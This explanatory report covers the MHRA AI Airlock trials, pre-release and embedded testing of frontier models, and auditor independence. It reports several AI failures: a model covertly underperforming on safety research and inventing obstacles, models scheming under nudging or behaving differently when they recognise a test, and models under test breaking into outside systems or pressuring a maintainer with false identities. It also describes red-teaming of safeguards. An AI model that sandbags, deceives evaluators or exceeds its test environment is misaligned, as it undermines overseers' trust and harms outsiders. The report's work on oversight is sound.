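The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the first phase, from April 2024 to March 2025. About 40 developers applied, most of them companies with 50 employees or fewer. The agency looked for products that could benefit patients, were new in some way, raised a question about the rules and were ready to test. It chose five, of which four finished and one dropped out because its developer became insolvent. Unless they only wanted a workshop, applicants needed their own data and somewhere to run the tests, so a company that needed a lab to supply patient records had little chance.

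The second phase began in April 2025 and took seven products from 51 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The health department is paying £1.2 million a year for a third phase from 2026 to 2029 (Pharmafile, *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost*, 2026). This phase is about monitoring products once hospitals are using them. Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the agency planned to select the first participants in November.

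### How a trial works

A trial starts with a question about the rules, such as how a developer should manage the risk that a language model will invent facts. MHRA staff and the developer write a test plan together, then gather evidence in one or more of three settings:

- In a simulation, regulators, clinicians, engineers and lawyers discuss the product and possible problems at a workshop.
- In a virtual test, the developer runs the product on stored or artificial data.
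- In a real-world test, the product runs where clinicians would use it, but nobody relies on its output to treat a patient.

The third setting is safer than the American state sandboxes, where products can affect real patients' care, but it also prevents the Airlock from finding out whether a product improves anyone's health.

While the tests run, staff look for gaps in existing laws and standards. For the question about AI inventing facts, they found 31 relevant documents and studied six closely. The trial ends with recommendations, mostly about what future guidance should cover.

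Taking part does not give a developer permission to sell anything, and the developer still needs to go through the usual approval process afterwards. In the pilot, the MHRA did not review the companies' technical files, see their test data or assess whether any product met the legal requirements. The agency also states on the programme's web page, *AI Airlock*, that the reports are not formal guidance.

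Developers in the Airlock test their own products, with close involvement from the regulator but no independent tester. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the agency helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, while the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results.

### A language model that answers from medical guidelines

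SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about diagnosis, drugs and referrals. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on official British guidelines and drug information. The trial tested whether this design could prevent hallucinations.

AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken. In the main test, in February 2025, doctors put randomly assigned clinical questions to one of the two systems without knowing which. Human evaluators checked all 872 responses. An earlier version had gone through a smaller test.

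| System | Questions | Hallucinations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, early test | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| SmartGuideline, later version | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, main test | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer. Its strict safety rules made it bad at understanding slightly reworded questions, and it had no drug data. The later version refused far less often. It still failed on a question about "referral criteria" for leg ulcers, although it answered one about signs that a patient needs referral.

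The result is impressive, but a system that hallucinated in 0.7% of its answers would have a 5% chance of producing no hallucinations in a test of 436 answers. A hospital whose doctors asked 1,000 questions a day could therefore get as many as seven hallucinations a day from a system that had passed this test.

The comparison also favoured SmartGuideline because it tested whether answers stayed close to the guidelines, which the product was built to do. Twelve of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations included information that was correct but did not match the source. Only seven, or 1.6% of its answers, included factual errors. AutoMedica did not have time to compare SmartGuideline with doctors looking up the guidelines themselves, the practice it would replace.

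AutoMedica counted an omission only when the system failed to answer or reported that it lacked the information, so an answer that gave the right drug but left out a dangerous interaction would not have counted. The share of accurate answers might have revealed such problems, but the report doesn't give that figure, even though it was the study's main measure of effectiveness.

The study then calculated a risk score for hallucinations by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT scored 3 × 3 = 9, or high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, or low risk. But SmartGuideline got the lowest severity rating because it had produced no hallucinations, and how much harm a false answer could do does not depend on how often one occurs. With the same severity rating as ChatGPT, SmartGuideline would have scored 2 × 3 = 6.

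The MHRA concluded that guidance should encourage retrieval-augmented generation, and that developers should check whether changes meant to reduce hallucinations cause more omissions. It did not settle how many hallucinations are acceptable or how developers should measure them. Hallucinations may be too rare to show up before a product goes on sale, so the agency wants doctors to report more of the ones they find.

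### Watching the AI that reads chest X-rays

FAMOS, made by Newton's Tree, monitors other companies' AI products in hospitals. It tracks changes in a product's input data and output, and how often staff agree with the output. A hospital can examine its own data in detail, while the product's developer and the MHRA would see only anonymous trends.

Newton's Tree tested FAMOS at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow with software from Qure.ai and Annalise that reads chest X-rays. FAMOS displayed new data with little delay and detected differences between the sites. For example, Glasgow's X-rays had twice as many artefacts (marks left by things such as jewellery) as those from Leeds.

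The X-ray readers' agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. Newton's Tree suspected automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without thinking. All four readers in Glasgow were trainees, and some worked at night. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and all worked normal hours.

Rising agreement could also mean that the trainees were learning. Suppose that the AI correctly classifies 90% of X-rays as normal or abnormal, and a trainee also gets 90% right, with unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

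agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

If the trainee improves to 98%, agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88%. It also rises to 88% if the trainee does not improve but automatically accepts the AI's answer for one X-ray in three, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.82 = 0.88. The trainee would catch 98% of the AI's mistakes in the first case and 60% in the second, but FAMOS would show 88% agreement in both. A hospital could tell the two cases apart by including X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis and checking what the trainee does when the AI is wrong.

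Each site had only four readers, so one person could also have caused the trend. Newton's Tree acknowledged this and wrote only that the results "may suggest" automation bias. The MHRA was less careful in its summary, which said the pilot had identified a pattern of over-reliance. The agency published the report before the analysis was finished.

The trial did not settle how large a change should trigger a warning, which involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold of a sepsis alarm. Workshop participants were also unsure whether the hospital or the developer should act on a warning. Some feared that reporting every disagreement between doctors and AI would overwhelm the national system for reporting safety problems.

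### Public results from private tests

Public money pays for the programme, so the MHRA does not lose a customer if a product does badly. It also publishes results with the products' names, which Singapore and CHAI leave to the participants. Some of those results are unflattering. Philips, for example, tested a language model for grading summaries of radiology reports, and it gave higher marks to summaries that recommended further treatment, even when radiologists thought the recommendation inappropriate. Philips also ran out of time to assess whether its product's summaries were clinically accurate.

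But publishing a developer's results does not make them independent. The MHRA expressed high confidence in findings supported by companies' test data and by workshop discussions, though it had not seen the data and elsewhere in the report called the workshop findings exploratory. Its advice to encourage retrieval-augmented generation rests partly on tests by a company that sells a product using it. The advice may well be right, since the technique is common and OncoFlow, a cancer product in the pilot, also benefited from it. The MHRA could have had someone else repeat the tests on new questions before recommending the technique.

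Regulators and companies met at least once a week during the pilot's first winter. This close contact helps a regulator understand new technology, but it could make staff reluctant to criticise a product they helped to test. Members of the supervising committees had to declare their interests and sign confidentiality agreements. The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot, and one participant told its researchers that these committees and the Airlock team acted as a "firewall" that preserved independence. The approved bodies need that separation most, because they advise on the trials and may later assess the same products for sale. The programme does not approve products, but companies told the researchers that taking part had raised their profile and given them more legitimacy.

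The Airlock has tested only eleven products. These tests can expose a problem with the rules, but hospitals cannot use the Airlock to check most of what they buy. The European facilities serve many more companies but cannot change the rules.

### What has changed in British rules

The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase produced 31. By early October 2026, the MHRA had not announced that any rule based on them was in force. Tougher requirements for monitoring devices after they are sold took effect soon after the pilot, but the government had drafted them before the results were available.

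The trials' clearest influence may be on how developers update their products. A developer may need a new assessment after a significant change, but the existing guidance is old and hard to apply to AI. One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer and the approved body agree in advance which changes are allowed and what tests each must pass. In the second phase, NHS England wrote such a plan for a tool that summarises a patient's records when the patient leaves hospital. Under the plan, for instance, the tool could not be updated with a new language model that produced too many hallucinations.

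Draft device regulations published in 2026 would give these plans a legal basis for products that approved bodies assess. The MHRA recommended such a law in its report on the second phase, but it had already published principles for the plans, and regulators in other countries were also interested. So the Airlock may have shaped the details of the change without being the reason for it.

Another trial exposed a problem with how the law classifies products. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes notes. Software that only records what people say faces lighter rules than software that helps with diagnosis, or may not count as a medical device. In real-world testing, about 39% of TORTUS's notes showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose without active safeguards, and 20% still did with them. One safeguard, meant to stop users from manipulating the system, had worked in virtual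 tests but made no significant difference in real-world testing because users weren't trying to manipulate it. The MHRA concluded that a developer's description of its product is not enough to determine which rules apply.

These findings went to a national commission of doctors and other experts that the MHRA had set up to advise it on new rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) also drew on surveys, public discussions and written evidence, so it is hard to isolate the Airlock's contribution. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The agency promised to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of 2026. It also promised a consultation in 2027 on which products count as medical devices and how strictly to regulate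 them.

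## Outside testing of the most capable models before release

Each product in the British trials had a stated purpose, such as answering doctors' questions from official guidelines. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, by contrast, can write software, tutor a child, plan a laboratory experiment or work for hours as an agent, and its developer promises no particular level of accuracy at any of these tasks. Outside testers therefore look for ways the model could cause serious harm.

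Testers who look for a hazard and don't find one know only that they couldn't find it with the time and access they had. A hospital that validates a sepsis alarm, by contrast, gets a figure it can compare with the developer's claim. Testers of finished applications, such as the firms in Singapore's programme, also have an easier task because they can at least check whether an airport chatbot answers travellers' questions correctly.

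### Who does the testing

Two government bodies test models before release. The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's technology ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Private testers include METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models.

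Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with METR, Apollo Research, a firm called Pattern Labs and both government institutes. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) and the versions it was considering for launch.

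The United States made the arrangement more formal in 2026. An executive order in June let companies give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* connects the timing to reports about Anthropic's Mythos model. Those reports strengthened the case for testing models before the public gets access. Under the framework that followed in August, companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release and in return get confidentiality, protection of their intellectual property and rules against leaks by insiders, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

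Testers need such rules because they hold valuable secrets. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Attackers have targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that let them run public models at its expense, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data.

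### What the testers look for

Testers first examine dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. They have to get the model's best performance by trying different instructions, giving it tools and letting it make many attempts, because a dangerous model can look safe if they don't try hard enough. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

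If a model has a dangerous capability, testers try to get around its safeguards, as an attacker would. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding separate programs that block harmful answers. A failure rate that would be excellent in a medical product may be too high here, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of defeating a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts, and somebody who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance. Testers especially look for a single method that defeats a safeguard on almost any request, since one person could discover it and share it.

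Outside testers also study how models behave when nobody has asked them for anything harmful. In December 2024, Apollo Research tested six leading models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. It found that several were capable of this when strongly nudged towards a goal. Its *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints.

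A model's behaviour is harder to test than its capabilities because the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Seeing its reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, helps testers. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns agents that the companies already use internally, so a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm from them.

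### Problems found before and after release

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests that led to changes in a product. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and was released that July, and GPT-5, released in August. The testers had prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that would not refuse harmful requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and in response the company made repairs to the product and changed how it enforced its policies. This is the company's own account, and some of the repairs may have come after release.

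CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its attack testing on the released product. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which is reassuring, but customers had already been exposed to serious flaws that the same testers might have found before release.

An outside review can also change what a company publishes without changing its product. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,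 it could judge the evidence partly because, during a previous review, it had seen five passages removed from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A more serious problem became known after the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to help with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as making models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem.

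A tester with 30 days could have run that comparison, but only if someone had thought of it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR and Apollo Research both assessed before its release, showed essentially no gap, so it would have given little warning. A tester of sepsis alarms, by contrast, knows in advance to count missed cases and false alarms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators a more lasting role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent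 chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported, but it can require redactions.

METR's first major report after the announcement shows how much those redactions can matter. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It also found that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company had not prevented an unwelcome finding. But METR warned that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

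METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where they have to trust METR's judgement, but they can't check it, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other customers, but the business it builds for this work could come to depend on Anthropic. Accenture also helps organisations adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms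 with a major developer. Anthropic would prefer governments or a shared fund to pay, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it means customers adopt the model before seeing a warning.

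| Evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR relies on donors; companies have supplied access and computing tokens | METR, without a company veto | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that redactions occurred |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Not settled either |
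| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear | Each assessor | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably the company that hires them | No public report required | Not specified |

The people at METR and Accenture can watch a model during training and talk to the staff who build it, which a tester with only the finished model can't do. But they may come to share the company's assumptions, or hesitate to upset people they see every day. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

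### When models under test reached real systems

Testers usually check whether a model can break into computers by building a network for it to attack. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

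An outside tester caused a similar incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 and had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. The model tried to tamper with a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

There are good reasons for both choices. Testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything, and a network without internet access is less realistic. But together, the two choices gave a capable model the means to harm people who had not agreed to take part. External validation of a sepsis alarm carries no comparable risk, because the tester runs it on stored records and nobody treats a patient based on the result.

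The institute replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. A written warning is therefore poor containment, and the test environment itself has to stop the model from reaching outsiders. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said that they were being tested, so they may be safer or only better at recognising a test.

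METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

An Anthropic model submitted visa applications while under test, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the first action by a new federal AI task force (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report such incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reporting would help other testers avoid the same mistake, but it begins only after a model has got out of its test environment.

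The main new commitment on containment is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. They have until 31 December to announce a plan for technical controls and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. These measures would cover tests the companies run themselves. The British institute and METR did not sign the accord, so they have to set their own rules for containment.

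### Auditors by the end of the year

The accord also calls for an internal team to check that the company's controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them again, and a board committee to receive both sets of findings and make sure the problems get fixed. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

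The deadline is for hiring an auditor, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date is set for the auditor to finish. The published commitments do not require companies to release the auditor's findings and include no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord may still have some force, because a company that signed in public and then hired nobody would have to explain why.

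Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. The text allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so METR or Accenture might satisfy it, and so might OpenAI's four assessors. The other signatories could choose a much less demanding firm, because the accord does not define what an auditor must be able to see.

An audit of this kind would be closer to ordinary product validation than a search for hazards is. If a company says its controls stop 99% of attempts to leave a test network, an auditor can try to reproduce that figure. But Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that companies rarely make claims standard enough for anyone to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on published tests of behaviour only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

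Cotra worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, and the accord's timetable illustrates the problem. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. Those standards are internal, so auditors could approve two companies that had met very different standards.

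## What happens when inspectors are not paid by those they inspect

The AI companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors. Developers pay the American Heart Association's lab for assessments, and CHAI's handbook relies largely on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. The strongest evidence that such arrangements can distort results comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

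Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the waste water and the chimneys, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. To prevent cheating, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

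### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, a random draw put 233 under the reform and left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
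- A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

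Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
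| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the surprise visits found that 59% did.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Firms that did this reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms.

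The reform plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made this difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, though they considered those readings genuine because the plants had a record of violations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

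The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's actions for readings more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

The random draw shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because the reform plants got the first three parts together. The bonus for accuracy came later, and when it began, the pollution that auditors reported at reform plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed.

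The evidence that the repeat measurements helped is weaker. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise check at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, since firms with extra income from the reform would then have done better work for all their clients.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment or the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for a lenient one. If auditors are assigned but nobody checks their work, the auditors can take a bribe or pocket the fee without measuring anything. An AI testing lab that set up a central fund and changed nothing else would be trying something the experiment did not test.

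Evidence from finance does suggest that payment itself affects inspectors' judgments. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This comparison was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

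### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a silicone gel other than the one in its approved design. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that about 30,000 French women were affected and more than 18,000 had their implants removed.

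TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess the quality system, examine the design documents and carry out periodic audits. It announced its visits in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all signs of the unapproved gel, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to take all necessary steps to investigate if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

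The dispute was then about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that it did (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, and the auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department's records. TÜV Rheinland argued that an auditor could have noticed the mismatch only by picking out one gel among many raw materials and calculating how much the implants needed, which made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

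A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes how the auditors found large and repeated departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down. They also recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to the manufacturer.

Courts in different countries reached different results. In 2021, a French appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation partly overturned that decision and another from Paris because both were inconsistent about dates, but it agreed that the certifier had a duty to investigate. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) explain that French courts again held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable. The German court ruled out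 patients' claims based on PIP's contract with TÜV Rheinland but allowed claims for breach of a duty to protect patients, none of which succeeded. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that the last German claim failed, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

PIP chose and paid its assessor, which may help explain why the auditors grew closer to the company. But the case does not prove that payment caused the failure. An auditor paid from a central pool could also have missed the fraud if it arrived on an announced date and read the same documents. PIP's audits lacked the unannounced repeat measurements used in the Gujarat reform. Laboratory tests of a few implants bought from a clinic would probably have exposed the fraud.

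An AI developer could similarly deceive a tester by submitting one version of a model and selling another, unless somebody compares the version in the audit trail with the one hospitals are using.

### Factories and AI products

AI testers have the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors if they depend on developers for repeat business. Some of the auditors apparently invented readings, but that would be risky for a lab that keeps unalterable records. A lenient AI tester is more likely to accept a convenient definition of the disease or leave out difficult patients. The experiment therefore suggests that the results of developer-paid tests will be biased in the developer's favor, but it doesn't show how large the bias will be.

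Pollution is also easier to check than an AI product. Two honest inspectors who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, and the law sets one limit for both. Outside testers of Epic's original sepsis alarm disagreed widely, partly because they defined sepsis differently. A repeat test can expose a dishonest tester only if someone has set the definition, the patients and the pass mark beforehand.

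Plants in Gujarat also had to file audits. The regulator could shut down a plant that did not, yet roughly three in ten plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. Most AI developers can decline to have their products tested. CHAI's heart failure lab struggled to attract developers even on terms that suited them, and a lab that chose their tester for them would probably struggle more.

The drop in pollution also depended on punishment. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually keep a bad test report private. If the lab published every report, lost sales might replace fines, but the experiment did not test the effect of publicity.

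European medical device assessment is more like the Gujarat audit system than the voluntary labs are, because it is compulsory for most medical AI and national authorities can act against illegal products. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body that assesses them, so Europe would be a natural place to try the Gujarat reform.

### Pooled fees and random assignment for AI

Several proposals for AI auditing include parts of the reform. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay, with a board to oversee auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to auditors the developer did not select. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on the audited company.

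Computing has a small precedent for assigned auditors. *The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023) sets rules for testing the performance of database software, and under those rules the benchmark's task force normally appoints an outside auditor.

A complete scheme for medical AI might work like this:

1. Every developer pays a fixed fee into a fund run by a regulator or another body independent of developers.
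2. That body approves the test plan, including the definition of the disease and the pass mark, before anyone knows who will do the test.
3. It draws a tester at random from those accredited for that kind of product and without financial ties to the developer.
4. The fund pays the tester the same amount whether the product passes or fails.
5. A second tester repeats one test in five, chosen at random, with the same version of the model and new records from the same hospitals.
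6. The body publishes the results, and testers whose figures are repeatedly too favourable lose pay or accreditation.

Suppose the fund tests 100 products a year at $50,000 per test and repeats 20 of the tests. The first tests cost $5 million and the repeats another $1 million, so each developer pays $60,000 before administrative costs. Duflo and colleagues estimated the gross cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant.

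The repeats would be a real deterrent. A tester who exaggerated k results would face a chance of 1 − 0.8^k that at least one came up for a repeat, which is 67% for five results and 89% for ten. But a repeat test is also subject to chance. If a model's true sensitivity is 90% and each tester has 100 true cases, the 95% margin for the difference between two honest results is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.083,

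or about 8 percentage points. The fund could catch gross exaggeration from one repeat, but would need many to detect a tester who added two or three points each time. A programme the size of Singapore's would have too few tests for this kind of check.

A flat fee creates another problem because AI products vary much more than textile plants. Testers would lose money on complicated products and might cut corners, so the fund would need several price bands. Public appointment also adds bureaucracy, which could delay audits and limit their supply, according to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024).

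Testers can be drawn at random only from those with the right expertise. A firm good at testing chatbots may know nothing about heart scans, and very few organisations can test the most capable general-purpose models. If only two testers qualify, a random draw does little, and each might go easy on the other when repeating its tests. Duflo and colleagues worried that even in Gujarat the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. A fund that offered steady work could attract more testers, and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* predicts that public appointment would bring in a wider range of skills.

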